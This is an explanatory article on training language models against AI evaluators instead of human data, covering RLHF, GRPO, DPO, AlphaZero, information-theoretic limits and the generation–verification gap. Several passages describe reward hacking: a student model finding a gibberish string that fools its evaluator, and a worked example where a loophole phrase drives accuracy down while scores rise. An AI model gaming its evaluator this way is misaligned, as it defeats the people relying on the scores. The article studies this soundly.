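# Whether AI systems can improve by training on AI evaluators instead of human data

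## Learning from human text and learning from an evaluator

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models, which are programs that continue text. Developers start with a model whose numbers are random and adjust them many times, and each adjustment needs some signal of which output would have been better. For most of the training, that signal has been human writing. In the first and longest stage, pretraining, the model learns to predict each next token (a word or piece of a word) in a vast body of text. In later stages, known together as fine-tuning, people compare or grade the model's answers, and further training makes the answers they preferred more probable. This use of human judgments is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

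The training signal can also come from an existing model. One model writes, a second model (the evaluator) scores or ranks the outputs, and training makes the high-scoring outputs more likely. Modest versions replace human graders with AI graders near the end of training, while the most radical version trains a new model without any human prose. Researchers disagree about whether an evaluator's judgments can give a model new abilities. It is also easy to misjudge how much human data a method removes, because a developer can stop using human graders and still depend on human questions, answer keys and text.

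### One sentence, learned in two ways

Take a story that begins "The kettle had been on for ten minutes when" and goes on "Ruth remembered that she had never filled it." Under imitation, the method of ordinary pretraining, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Training then raises the probability of the token that really came next, and moves on to the following one. For a document of $T$ tokens the quantity to reduce is

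$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t} \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

where $x_t$ is the token at position $t$, $x_{<t}$ is everything before it, and $p_\theta$ is the probability under a model with parameters $\theta$. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, use this loss, averaged over all documents. If the model gave "Ruth" a chance of one in a hundred, that position adds about 4.6 to the sum; at one in two it adds 0.7. The formula gives no credit for "the phone rang", though most readers would accept it just as well.

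With an evaluator, the model writes several continuations of its own, such as "the lid began to rattle", "the phone rang", "it was ten minutes" and perhaps a string of nonsense. The evaluator ranks them, and training favours the better ones. "The phone rang" is now rewarded, but the model learns nothing about Ruth. If the document had gone on to state a fact the model did not know, that fact would have appeared among the ranked continuations only if the model had happened to guess it. Imitating a 128-token passage also gives the model 128 targets, whereas a judgement of which of two such passages is better carries at most one bit.

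### The evaluator loop

The model in training is called the policy, and each output sampled from it is a rollout. A system from Meta, which Tan, Lanchantin and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improving Training & Thinking*, describe, shows the whole loop:

1. The policy receives a prompt. Here it is the earlier part of a pretraining document, cut off before a chunk of 128 tokens. In fine-tuning it is more often a question or an instruction.
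2. The policy produces several rollouts. Sampling involves chance, so they differ.
3. The evaluator compares them two at a time. Its instructions are to pick the more coherent continuation and, if both are coherent, the one that is more factual and otherwise better.
4. The verdicts become a reward, the number that training tries to raise. A rollout gets 1 for each comparison it wins and 0 for each it loses, and its reward is the average. Four rollouts take six comparisons; sixteen take 120.
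5. The update changes the policy's parameters so that well-rewarded outputs become more probable, and the loop starts again with another prompt.

The standard form of the last step is the policy gradient. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, give it as

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\left[\hat{A}(q,a)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid q)\right]$$

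Here $q$ is the prompt, $a$ is a rollout, $\pi_\theta(a \mid q)$ is the probability the policy assigns to that rollout, and $J$ is the expected reward. Moving the parameters along the gradient of $\log \pi_\theta$ makes the rollout more likely. The advantage $\hat{A}$ sets how far to move, and a negative advantage reverses the direction. Imitation has the same form, except that the text comes from a person instead of the policy and the weight on the gradient is always positive.

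One common way to compute the advantage, from a method called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), is to compare each rollout with the others for the same prompt. With $G$ rollouts and rewards $r_1$ to $r_G$,

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

A rollout's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If the four kettle continuations win three, two, one and none of their three comparisons, their rewards are 1, 0.67, 0.33 and 0, and their advantages are about +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. Because rewards are judged relative to the group, a mediocre continuation gains probability whenever the others are worse. If the evaluator scores all four the same, the model learns nothing from that prompt.

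GRPO also limits changes to the policy in two ways. It clips the update, which limits how far one batch can shift the policy, and it penalizes the policy for drifting from a reference copy. Developers want these limits because the evaluator's score is only a stand-in for quality, and a policy can find ways to raise the score without doing the task any better, a failure called reward hacking.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses less of the ranking. For each prompt, it takes the highest-scoring output as "chosen" and the lowest-scoring as "rejected", then raises the probability of the chosen output relative to the rejected one. Tan and colleagues used DPO because it can learn from text that the policy did not generate. This let them rank the human original, and a stronger model's rewrite of it, alongside the policy's rollouts. Early in training, when the rollouts are poor, the policy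 learns mostly from those two added texts.

### What people supply

People contribute four things to training. They write the text that a model learns to imitate in pretraining. They write tasks, meaning the questions, instructions and problems the model responds to. For some tasks they provide reference answers, such as the solution to a maths problem or a set of tests for a program. They also judge particular outputs, for instance by marking the second of two replies as better than the first.

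A training method can remove one kind of human input and still depend on others. When the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its reasoning model R1 on mathematics, a program compared each final answer with a known solution, so nobody had to judge the model's attempts, but the training still needed a source of problems and solutions. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a September 2025 report from a group that tracks trends in AI, cites an estimate that R1's reasoning training turned tens of millions of tokens of human data into trillions of generated ones. By that estimate, the training still used human data, but it generated at least ten thousand tokens for each human one.

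An evaluator can also depend on human data in a way that is easy to miss. To train one of their evaluators, Tan and colleagues had a larger model spoil passages of pretraining text, then rewarded the evaluator for telling the original from the spoiled version. No person compared the passages, but the right answer was always the one from the pretraining documents, which are mostly human writing.

The term "self-improvement" also leaves open which inputs have been removed. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) defines it as improvement without continuous human supervision, a definition that allows teacher models, reward models and outside verifiers.

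### Three strengths of the proposal

The weakest version replaces human verdicts with AI verdicts in fine-tuning. This is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), and a well-known example is Anthropic's Constitutional AI, which uses written principles to guide the verdicts. The model has already been pretrained on human text by this stage, so the evaluator reduces only the need for human grading.

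A stronger version, used in the Meta system, applies the evaluator's verdicts during pretraining but keeps the human text. Documents supply the prompts, and the evaluator can compare the original continuation with the model's rollouts, so the human text is one candidate among several rather than the only correct answer.

In the strongest version, a new model learns from AI verdicts alone. *Planning in LLMs*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, includes a proposal to start with an untrained model and have an existing one rank its output. An untrained model produces gibberish, and if the evaluator cannot rank one piece above another, every advantage is zero. To test this, the proposer drew three strings of ten random tokens and asked ChatGPT-3.5 which was closest to coherent English. Its first ranking agreed with the proposer's own only on the best string, but in two repeats with the order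 shuffled, the full ranking matched. Three strings are far too few to show that training would work, but the results suggest that the training signal need not be zero at the start. The proposer also suggested beginning with short strings and lengthening them as the output became coherent.

Even this version depends on human text, because the evaluator learned from human writing. Another participant pointed out that the token vocabulary did too, since an algorithm had derived it from a large English corpus. This partly explains why the random strings looked less random than expected.

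| Version | Text | Tasks | Reference answers | Judgements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI verdicts in fine-tuning | Kept, in pretraining | Usually kept | Kept if the evaluator uses a key | Replaced by AI |
| AI verdicts in pretraining | Kept, as prompts and sometimes as candidates | Text fragments take their place | The original passage may serve as one | Replaced by AI |
| AI verdicts alone | Absent for the new model, present in the evaluator's past | Open: people or models could write them | Not required | Replaced by AI |

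### A ladder of receding supervision

Yang, Fu and colleagues, whose survey appeared in August 2026, sort methods by what people must go on providing while the model learns. Their ladder has five levels:

- L0, per-instance human supervision: every training example comes with a human answer, preference or judgement.
- L1, human-grounded evaluation: a reusable evaluator encodes human criteria and applies them to many outputs.
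- L2, reward beyond human evaluation: the reward comes from the model's own confidence, from agreement among its samples, from available references or from observable results in an environment. Tasks still come mainly from outside.
- L3, experience beyond human design: the training process generates or selects its own tasks and environments, within goals and limits that people set.
- L4, autonomous co-evolution: feedback, tasks and policy all adapt together, and people confine themselves to intent, safety constraints and independent oversight. The authors present this level as an ideal.

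The levels describe sources of supervision, so one training pipeline can use several. RLHF uses L0 when people state their preferences and L1 when a reward model trained on those preferences scores new outputs. A maths problem with an answer key can count as L0, even though a program does the marking, because each new problem needs a new key. RLAIF is only at L1, one level above grading by hand, because the evaluator applies standards that originally came from people.

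The survey warns that the ladder describes who does the work while the model trains, not capability or reliability. Even at the top, people may have set the goals, written the original data and built the tools and environments. Each step up also brings its own errors. Rewards based on agreement can reinforce a mistake that all the samples share, and generated tasks can be invalid or too easy to teach anything.

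The ladder also leaves out pretraining text. A system at L4 could have been pretrained on trillions of tokens of human text, while a new model trained only on AI verdicts could be as low as L1 if the evaluator applied human criteria to human-written prompts. The ladder and the table above therefore measure different things, and a claim that a method has moved "beyond human supervision" needs to be checked against both.

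### Why the proposal attracts interest

The most recent estimate of the stock of public human text, made by Epoch AI in 2025, is between 100 trillion and 1,000 trillion tokens. Epoch AI projects that the largest training runs could use all of that text before 2030. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about language models, reported in July that Thinking Machines had trained its model Inkling on 45 trillion tokens. Epoch AI finds that training datasets have grown 2.7-fold a year. At that rate, a dataset of Inkling's size would pass 100 trillion tokens in about ten months and 1,000 trillion in a little over three years. These times are rough, because Inkling's total includes images, audio and video, and Epoch AI thinks the growth in human data may slow.

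In 2022, Epoch AI researchers predicted that high-quality text would be fully used by 2024. Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) revised this forecast in *Will we run out of data?* after other work showed that carefully filtered web pages could outperform curated collections, and that a model could train on the same text several times without much harm. They estimated an effective stock of about 300 trillion tokens, which developers would exhaust between 2026 and 2032. The 2025 estimate gives the same range, and Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) still quotes it, so both look more like repetitions of the 2024 estimate than independent support for it.

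New writing will not keep up with the computing used for pretraining. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports that web data grows by 3% a year, while that computing increases fourfold. Repeating text helps for a while. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) cites a 2023 finding that up to four passes over the same text work almost as well as new text, after which the gains shrink rapidly. More of the web is also being written by AI. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) estimates that about one in four crawlable pages contained AI-generated text in August 2026. *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Chavda, 2026), from the Pew Research Center, found signs of AI writing or substantial AI editing on one in ten of 10,000 pages collected in July. One month cannot explain the difference, so the exact share is uncertain, but by either estimate a new crawl no longer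 contains only human writing.

Training on evaluators is only one possible response to a shortage of human text. Epoch AI suggests that images, video and other media might increase the public stock of data tenfold or more, if they prove useful. In small experiments, Xu and colleagues randomly masked parts of the text during training, and they estimate that this helped about as much as having 1.3 times as much unique data. Developers can also train models to imitate text written by models, though Stanford HAI sees no definitive evidence that this synthetic data can fully make up for missing human data in pretraining.

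The case for evaluators in particular depends more on the cost of human supervision. Yang, Fu and colleagues note that every new task needs an answer, a test or a preference, which are expensive to produce in expert fields. Once an evaluator is built, it can grade as many rollouts as its owner will pay to run.

Some tasks are too hard for people to grade. Yang, Xerri and colleagues argue that as models approach or pass human ability in a field, human feedback may stop carrying enough information to improve them. Long chains of reasoning are already hard for people to grade well before that point. Overcoming this limit is the most ambitious reason for using an AI evaluator and the hardest to act on, because people who cannot grade the work cannot easily tell whether the evaluator grades it correctly. Mathematics and programming allow external checks, such as running the code or verifying a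 formal proof, whose results do not depend on a model's opinion. No such check exists for an essay or a piece of strategic advice.

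## The argument over where improvement would come from

The case for training on AI verdicts starts with the fact that judging is often easier than producing. Finding the factors of 8,051 by hand takes a while, but checking that 83 × 97 equals 8,051 takes a moment. If the same is true of language models and prose, a model can pick out continuations that are better than the ones it usually writes, and training can bring its usual writing up to that level. Researchers call a formal version of this difference between judging and producing the generation–verification gap.

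Judging an output can also be as hard as producing it, or harder. Almost anyone could invent a believable paragraph about a minor medieval siege, and very few readers could tell whether it was true. The argument fails for any task where the outputs an evaluator picks from a model are no better, by some outside standard, than outputs picked at random.

Tan and colleagues add that a fully trained model has absorbed information from its entire training data and can apply it to a single example. Suppose one document gives the wrong year for a treaty. A model trained to imitate that document learns the wrong year, but an evaluator trained on a thousand other documents with the right year can give a higher score to a continuation that corrects it. They therefore expect the new model to get a better training signal than the evaluator had. Errors that run through the whole corpus would survive, because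 the evaluator learned them too. A fair test of whether the evaluator's judgments add anything would compare the new model with one that simply imitates text the evaluator wrote, since that text draws on the same knowledge.

The third argument is that imitation trains a model to match its examples, whereas a model trained on judgements of its output can be rewarded for doing better than any of them. The proposer in *Planning in LLMs* imagined the mathematician John von Neumann ranking every output of a model during training, and expected that model to surpass existing ones in the fields von Neumann knew. No person could rank that much text, so an AI would have to do it. But the thought experiment is persuasive largely because of von Neumann's judgement, and the AI would need to judge comparably well.

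### Gwern Branwen's objection

Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on AI, replied in the same discussion. Branwen accepted that a language model could probably rank gibberish but asked, "where does improvement come from?" A training loop can use computation to draw out what is already implicit in a model, or it can add new data, which must come from somewhere. A student model that learns only from an existing model's feedback gets no data about the world that the existing model lacked. Branwen saw no gain from computation either. Training a model on its own long chains of reasoning lets it reach the same results faster, but a quick verdict on a string involves no such reasoning.

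Branwen therefore expected the student to find an "extremely-specific gibberish attack on the teacher", meaning an odd string that scores well, and to lose variety without learning much language. This is plausible given how many strings are possible. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, which allows roughly 10<sup>47</sup> strings of ten tokens. Hardly any of them are English, and training on human text does little to make an evaluator score the rest sensibly. The proposer agreed that a student was far more likely to stumble on a way to trick the evaluator than to develop a robust understanding of language.

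Branwen also predicted that if models that already write well train on their own best outputs, the gains would stop after two or three rounds. A model that has learned to produce only its better outputs can no longer tell which of those are better still. GRPO adds another problem because it rescales each group's scores. When the scores are nearly tied, this turns tiny and perhaps arbitrary differences into full-sized advantages, so the model would keep training on noise. *Self-Improving VLM Judges Without Human Annotations* (2025) reports that an evaluator of images and text improved over four rounds of training on its own data. The share of that data good enough to keep rose from 19% to 43%, with the largest gains early. This early result fits neither a hard stop nor steady growth.

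### The replies

The proposer's best counterexample was Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition system, whose second version produced 80% of the training data for its third. Branwen answered that the second version was transcribing real recordings, so new data entered at every step. Nobody would expect much from a seventh version if each version had trained on free-form output from the one before, with no audio.

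Another participant conceded that a loop without new data can give only a bounded improvement, but saw no reason for the bound to be low. Language models at the time were poor at noticing their own reasoning errors, and this participant proposed a cycle to train that skill:

1. Give the model a valid chain of reasoning and have it describe a mistake someone might make there.
2. Have it write a version of the chain that contains the mistake.
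3. Have it find the first error in the faulty chain.
4. Give it the location of the error and have it try to recover.
5. Show it the faulty chain, the attempted recovery and the original, and have it judge whether the recovery worked.
6. Have it decide whether the whole case is a good example for the next round of training.

Because the error was planted, the model already has the correct chain in step 5 and can judge by comparing two texts, which is easier than solving the problem. The cycle still needs valid chains, though, and planted errors may differ from the ones a model makes unprompted. The cycle would fail at its purpose if training improved recovery only from planted errors.

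Branwen replied that such gains were real and partly explained why language models worked so well, but that they ran out quickly. The participant who proposed the cycle also agreed that it could not start from nothing, since the first evaluator would need pretraining data. They were ruling out a process with no human data at all, which is a more extreme idea than a new model learning from a pretrained evaluator.

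The proposer kept arguing for learning from scratch, saying that humans had done so through billions of years of genetic evolution and thousands of years of cultural evolution. This is weak support for AI evaluators, because evolution had an external check. Organisms that misjudged their surroundings tended to die, regardless of how other organisms judged them.

Branwen also sketched a loop that would meet the objection. A model builds a large tree of arguments, calculates which uncertain premise would change the conclusions most, and asks a person or runs an experiment to settle it. It then retrains on the answer, which is new data, and on everything that follows from it. The loop still uses human judgement, but on the questions where it would teach the model most. Branwen expected many of these questions to look absurd, such as whether a box of nails would beat a bowl of jelly in a fight.

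### What AlphaZero had

The model for learning without human examples is a series of game programs from DeepMind. AlphaGo began by imitating expert games of Go. AlphaGo Zero used no human games, and AlphaZero extended its method to chess and shogi. The method works as follows:

1. A neural network looks at a position and gives a probability $p(a)$ for each legal move $a$, along with a forecast $v$ of the result.
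2. A search explores many lines of play from that position, guided by the network, and spends more effort on promising moves. The share of effort each move receives, $\pi(a)$, is usually a better guide than $p(a)$, because the search has looked ahead.
3. The program plays both sides this way until the game ends, and the rules determine the result $z$, which is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss.
4. Training moves the network's probabilities towards the search's choices and its forecast towards the true result.

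Apart from a term that keeps the parameters small, the quantity to reduce is

$$\ell = (z - v)^2 - \sum_a \pi(a)\log p(a)$$

The second term has the same form as the loss for imitating human text. AlphaZero also learns by imitation, but it imitates its own search, which keeps choosing better moves than the network alone as the network improves.

Exact rules, search and a true winner all help Go programs improve without human data. Branwen's explanation is that the tree of possible games contains everything in Go, so a simulated game is as real as one played on a board, and a program can turn computation into data without limit. MuZero, a later DeepMind system, learned its own model of the rules, and Branwen noted that real games could correct any errors in that model.

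An AI evaluator of prose has exact rules to work with only in the trivial sense that adding a token produces a longer text. No rule determines whether the text is true or how a reader will respond to it. Search is more feasible for prose. *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models* reports significant gains when language models searched ahead in chess, Connect Four and Hex, even without calls to an outside game engine. Ranking several drafts of a paragraph is a shallow search of the same kind.

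The most serious problem is that training on an AI evaluator has no equivalent of $z$, the actual result of a game in AlphaZero. When AlphaZero's network overrates a position, the program plays into it, loses, and the forecast falls. But if an evaluator overrates a turn of phrase, the policy writes it more often and the evaluator rates it highly again. In effect, the evaluator's score replaces $z$ with another forecast, which nothing in the loop corrects.

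Even rewarding a system for actually winning a game does not preserve the variety of moves it considers. Without any search, AlphaGo's reward-trained move network won 85% of its games against Pachi, a program that ran 100,000 simulations per move. Yet the network that had only imitated human experts guided AlphaGo's search better, and DeepMind used it in the final program. DeepMind's researchers supposed that people consider a more diverse set of promising moves, while reward training concentrates on the single best one.

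In *Absolute Zero*, one model sets itself programming tasks and learns by solving them, with no external data at this stage. It isn't a counterexample to Branwen, because a program that runs code validates the tasks and checks the answers, which gives the system exact rules and a true result. The starting model had also already been pretrained. A counterexample would be a loop in which a model's opinion replaced the code runner and the policy kept improving for just as long on a test outside the loop.

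### Why a limit on information is not a limit on ability

A theorem from information theory, the data-processing inequality, seems to settle the matter in Branwen's favour. Let $W$ stand for facts about the world, $D$ for the human text that records some of them, $E$ for an evaluator trained on that text and $S$ for a student trained on the evaluator's verdicts. If each learns about the world only from the one before it, then

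$$I(W;S) \le I(W;E) \le I(W;D)$$

Here $I(W;S)$, the mutual information, is the number of bits by which knowing the student would reduce uncertainty about the world. Processing can lose information about $W$ but never add any. If no document recorded the depth of a lake, or anything that would let one work it out, no amount of ranking will teach the student that depth.

The theorem applies only if no outside information enters the chain. Real documents used as prompts, a program's output or one answer from a person can each add some. The theorem therefore doesn't cover Tan and colleagues' system, where the policy receives human text throughout. If a student reliably stated facts missing from its evaluator's training, that would show that information had entered from elsewhere, not that the theorem was wrong.

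Branwen's later essay, *AI Cannibalism Can Be Good*, argues that the inequality "means much less than meets the eye" even for a closed chain. The inequality measures what an ideal reasoner could extract from the data with unlimited computation, and no real model comes close to that. The rules of chess fit on a few pages and determine the best move in every position, yet someone who has just read them plays badly. If the chess engine Stockfish plays many games and a language model trains on the transcripts, the model can learn to play good fast chess without searching. The transcripts contain no information beyond the rules, but training on them stores the engine's computation in the model's weights, its adjustable numbers.

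The same can happen with an evaluator. A model writes $n$ answers, the evaluator picks the best, and the model trains on that one. Afterwards the model can often do in one attempt what used to take $n$. Branwen describes this as training a model to be as smart as $n$ copies of itself. This process partly answers the question from the forum, because sampling and selecting are a slow computation that training can compress. Several evaluators can do better than one, even if they learned from much the same data, because they compute in slightly different ways and are less likely to miss the same errors.

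This kind of gain is also limited, because selection is useless if none of the $n$ answers is good or if the evaluator cannot recognise the good one. If stored computation is the whole source of improvement, a closed loop should help with reasoning, consistency and style, where the model can improve its answers using what it has already learned, but not with facts missing from its training data. An experiment could test this prediction by measuring performance on both kinds of question before and after training.

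The essay also gives a case in which an old model supplies real data. OpenAI has stated that it deleted the original training datasets of GPT-3, its 2020 model, so GPT-3 may retain information from books that its successors were not trained on. An evaluator can be a source of new information for one developer even when all of that information comes from data that someone once stored.

### How much a verdict can carry

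Most of the essay concerns training on text that models wrote, but an evaluator's verdict carries much less information than a text. A choice among $k$ options carries at most $\log_2 k$ bits, and less when the outcome is predictable. If the evaluator would pick the first of two options nine times in ten, its verdict carries about 0.47 bits on average.

Suppose a partly trained model is learning to imitate a human passage and assigns each token a probability of about one in eight. Each token then carries about 3 bits of information, and a 128-token passage carries about 384.

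| Training signal | Most it can carry | Outputs the policy must write |
|---|---|---|
| Better of two | 1 bit | 2 |
| Best and worst of 16, as in DPO | 7.9 bits | 16 |
| Complete ranking of 16 | 44 bits | 16 |
| Best of 1,024 | 10 bits | 1,024 |
| Imitation of 128 tokens at 3 bits each | 384 bits | None |

When the evaluator picks a single winner, each further bit of information requires twice as many outputs. Two-way verdicts require fewer outputs per bit, but matching the information in one human passage would still take at least 384 verdicts. If the policy wrote two new 128-token continuations for each verdict, it would generate about 98,000 tokens.

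These figures make imitation look somewhat better than it is. Many of the 384 bits encode incidental details of the passage, such as the name Ruth in the kettle story, while a single bit about which continuation makes sense may be more useful. AlphaGo Zero also shows that a learner can start from scratch with an outcome signal that carries little information. A finished game of Go yields at most one bit, but the search supplies a full set of target probabilities for every move.

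An evaluator can provide more information by explaining its judgments. Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, call the usual one bit per rollout "unreasonably uninformative" and study written critiques, which contain more information than a score and are easier to obtain than a full demonstration. In one of their methods, the policy answers a question, receives a critique and writes a second answer. Training then makes the policy more likely to give that second answer on its first try, without a critique. In the other, the policy also learns to predict the critique. Both methods beat ordinary GRPO on reasoning puzzles, competition mathematics and creative writing. Rewarding good answers over both turns, without either method, improved the second answer but did little for the first.

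Their results weaken the bit-count objection to AI evaluators in general, but not to evaluators that give only a score. They also started from models that could already understand a critique. A pretrained model already has many abilities, and choosing among them takes few bits, which helps explain how one-bit rewards can change its behaviour so much. If an untrained model, which has no such abilities, learned fluent English from verdicts containing far fewer bits than imitation needs, the bit count would look misleading.

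### Consequences instead of judgements

David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, think that human data and human judgement are both the wrong foundation for improving AI. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they object to "prejudgement", in which an expert rates an action without seeing what it leads to. An agent trained this way cannot discover a strategy that the expert fails to appreciate, and they call the resulting ceiling "impenetrable". For example, when AlphaGo played the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, professional commentators at first took its 37th move in the second game for a mistake. A human grader might well have marked the move down, but AlphaGo won the game.

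The argument applies at least as strongly to an AI evaluator that learned its standards from human writing. Silver and Sutton imagine an agent trained on the reasoning of 5,000 years ago, which might explain a physical problem through spirits, and one trained on that of 300 years ago, which might use Newton's mechanics. People got past each stage by running experiments. Silver and Sutton expect any agent that doesn't test its ideas against the world in this way to become an "echo chamber" of existing human knowledge.

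In "Welcome to the Era of Experience", David Silver and Richard Sutton want AI systems to learn from "grounded" rewards, which come from consequences in the world. A health assistant could learn from its user's resting heart rate and sleep, a language tutor from exam results, and a materials-science system from a material's measured strength. People can still supply the signal. Someone who eats a cake and reports that it was good is giving a grounded reward, while an expert who rates the recipe without tasting the cake is prejudging it. Their leading example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that started from about 100,000 human proofs in a formal language and generated a hundred million more by working with a proof checker. It later reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

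AlphaProof is good evidence for external checks, but checking a proof is more like applying the rules of Go than observing the consequences of medical advice. The ceiling is also higher than the word "impenetrable" suggests, because expert verdicts limit an agent to what the expert can recognise as good, which may be well beyond what the expert could produce. It would count against the claim if a policy trained only on opinions designed stronger materials than the evaluator could, and kept finding better ones as training went on.

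The proposal still relies on a learned evaluator. No single measurement captures what a user wants, so Silver and Sutton suggest a neural network that selects and combines signals to suit the user's goal, and that is corrected over time by the user's satisfaction. The network's output would therefore determine which consequences count. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, agrees with them about where AI is heading, but in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* he disputes their view that they know, at least in outline, how to make such agents follow human commands or care about human welfare.

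Silver has since left DeepMind to build a company on these ideas. His London firm, Ineffable Intelligence, raised $1.1 billion at a $5 billion valuation in April 2026 (Kahn, 2026, *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*), and by September it had hired four of his former DeepMind colleagues. *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, published by its investor Sequoia Capital, describes the plan as reinforcement learning with no pretraining and no human data. Silver's reason, given in a talk reported by Physics World, is that supplying what humans already know doesn't explain how an AI "can learn for itself to solve problems".

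This plan is a rival to the strongest version of the evaluator proposal, because it would also exclude the human knowledge in an evaluator. People would still choose the environment and the reward, and the plan depends on finding an environment rich enough to teach general skills. The plan would look mistaken if agents trained this way kept mastering games and simulations without becoming useful outside them.

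Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again* summarises the "big world hypothesis" of Sutton and Khurram Javed, who cofounded a separate company called Oak Lab. The hypothesis is that the world is vastly more complex than any agent or simulator, so every approximation of it needs continual updating. Sutton and Javed call synthetic data "a big mistake". By the same reasoning, an evaluator whose training has ended is also a fixed approximation, and a policy that keeps learning from it will eventually meet cases that the evaluator judges badly.

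## Mathematical results on evaluation and self-improvement

How far an evaluator can raise a model depends on how well it separates the model's good outputs from its bad ones, and researchers can measure that before they train anything. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, gave the measurement a formal definition. Let $u(x,y)$ be the true quality of output $y$ for prompt $x$, for instance 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The average quality of a model $f$ is then

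$$Q(f) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim f(\cdot\mid x)}\,[u(x,y)]$$

An evaluator $g$ has no access to $u$. It gives each output a score $\hat{u}_g(x,y)$ of its own, and a function $w$ turns the score into a weight. Multiplying the model's probabilities by these weights gives a new distribution,

$$f_w(y\mid x) \propto f(y\mid x)\; w\big(\hat{u}_g(x,y)\big)$$

If $w$ is 1 above some threshold and 0 below it, this simply discards every output that the evaluator marks down. Reinforcement learning with a penalty for drifting from the old policy corresponds to a smoother weight, the exponential of the score divided by the strength of the penalty. The generation–verification gap is the gain in true quality from the reweighting:

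$$\text{gap}(f,g) = Q(f_w) - Q(f)$$

The gap can be negative if the evaluator tends to prefer worse outputs. It also has to be small for a model that is already right 99% of the time, so Song and colleagues also define a relative gap, which divides the gain on each prompt by the room left for improvement and then averages over prompts.

The definition does not involve training. Training adds an error $\varepsilon$, the amount by which the retrained model falls short of the quality of the reweighted distribution, so one round improves the model by at least $\text{gap}(f,g) - \varepsilon$. The definition is useful partly because accuracy after training can mislead. Song and colleagues found that some of their retrained models improved by more than the gap, and the extra improvement came from learning to put answers in the format that the test required.

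### From 30% to 66%, and perhaps to 90%

Suppose a model is right 30% of the time, and its evaluator accepts 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, the evaluator accepts 27 of the 30 right ones and 14 of the 70 wrong ones, so 27 of the 41 accepted answers are right, or about 66%. The gap between this accuracy and the model's original 30% is about 36 percentage points. The relative gap divides that by the model's original error rate, giving 0.36/0.70, or about 0.51. If retraining reproduces the accepted mixture exactly, the retrained model is right about 66% of the time.

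The next round depends on why the evaluator made its mistakes. If they are fresh accidents each time, the same rates apply again. With $a_n$ for accuracy after $n$ rounds,

$$\frac{a_{n+1}}{1-a_{n+1}} = \frac{0.9}{0.2}\cdot\frac{a_n}{1-a_n}$$

Each round multiplies the odds of a right answer by 4.5, which raises accuracy from 30% to 66% after one round, 90% after two, and about 98% after three. If an evaluator's errors are independent, averaging a hundred of its judgments of the same answer would almost always show whether that answer is right. Such an evaluator effectively already contains the information needed to tell right answers from wrong ones, and the loop only extracts it.

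Now suppose the evaluator always errs on the same answers, as it would if it had learned a false rule of algebra. In the second round, it again accepts the 14 wrong answers and 27 right ones that it accepted in the first. Because it rejects nothing, the gap is zero and accuracy stays at 66% however often the loop repeats.

The arithmetic also assumes that the model has a 30% chance of answering each question correctly. If it instead always gets the same 30% of questions right and the rest wrong, no evaluator can help. 66% of the accepted answers would still be right, but only because the evaluator had rejected most answers to the questions the model gets wrong, and the model would still fail all of those questions.

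In practice, the gains soon stop. Song and colleagues retrained four Qwen-1.5 models, with 7 to 72 billion parameters, on school-level maths problems and found that the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at a similar rate for all sizes. They suggest this happened because the models converged on wrong answers to some questions. This is much closer to the case of fixed errors than to that of fresh ones.

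### How accuracy can fall below the ceiling

Discarding rejected answers leaves the proportions among the accepted ones unchanged, so 66% is both the minimum and the maximum when errors don't change. In reinforcement learning, however, the policy keeps producing new outputs, and those the evaluator accepts most reliably become more common relative to the rest.

To see the effect, add one loophole to the example with fresh errors. One output in a hundred contains a form of words that the evaluator always accepts, although the answer is wrong. The other 99 behave as before. In each round right answers keep 90% of their weight, ordinary wrong answers keep 20% and the loophole keeps all of its weight, so

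$$a_n = \frac{0.297 \times 0.9^n}{0.297 \times 0.9^n + 0.693 \times 0.2^n + 0.01}$$

| Round | Fresh errors | Fixed errors | Fresh errors and one loophole |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 1 | 66% | 66% | 64% |
| 2 | 90% | 66% | 86% |
| 4 | 99% | 66% | 95% |
| 10 | Nearly 100% | 66% | 91% |
| 30 | Nearly 100% | 66% | 56% |
| 50 | Nearly 100% | 66% | 13% |

The loophole is almost unnoticeable for the first four rounds. By round 41 the model is worse than when it started, though the evaluator's average score has risen the whole time. A policy that actively searches could reach that point sooner by learning to add the same words to every answer.

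Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derived the general condition for GRPO. Let $p$ be the share of wrong answers, $\eta$ the learning rate and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the reward. In the simplest case, with one kind of right answer and one kind of wrong answer,

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{Y}{\sigma}\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

where $Y$ is the rate at which the evaluator accepts right answers minus the rate at which it accepts wrong ones. The basic example has $Y = 0.9 - 0.2 = 0.7$. As long as $Y$ stays positive, wrong answers die out, and noise in the verdicts affects how fast this happens but not the outcome ("rate, not fate"). If $Y$ is negative, wrong answers take over. Rad and colleagues trained a model with 3 billion parameters on Python tasks, added artificial errors to the verdicts, and found the predicted switch from improvement to decline at $Y = 0$.

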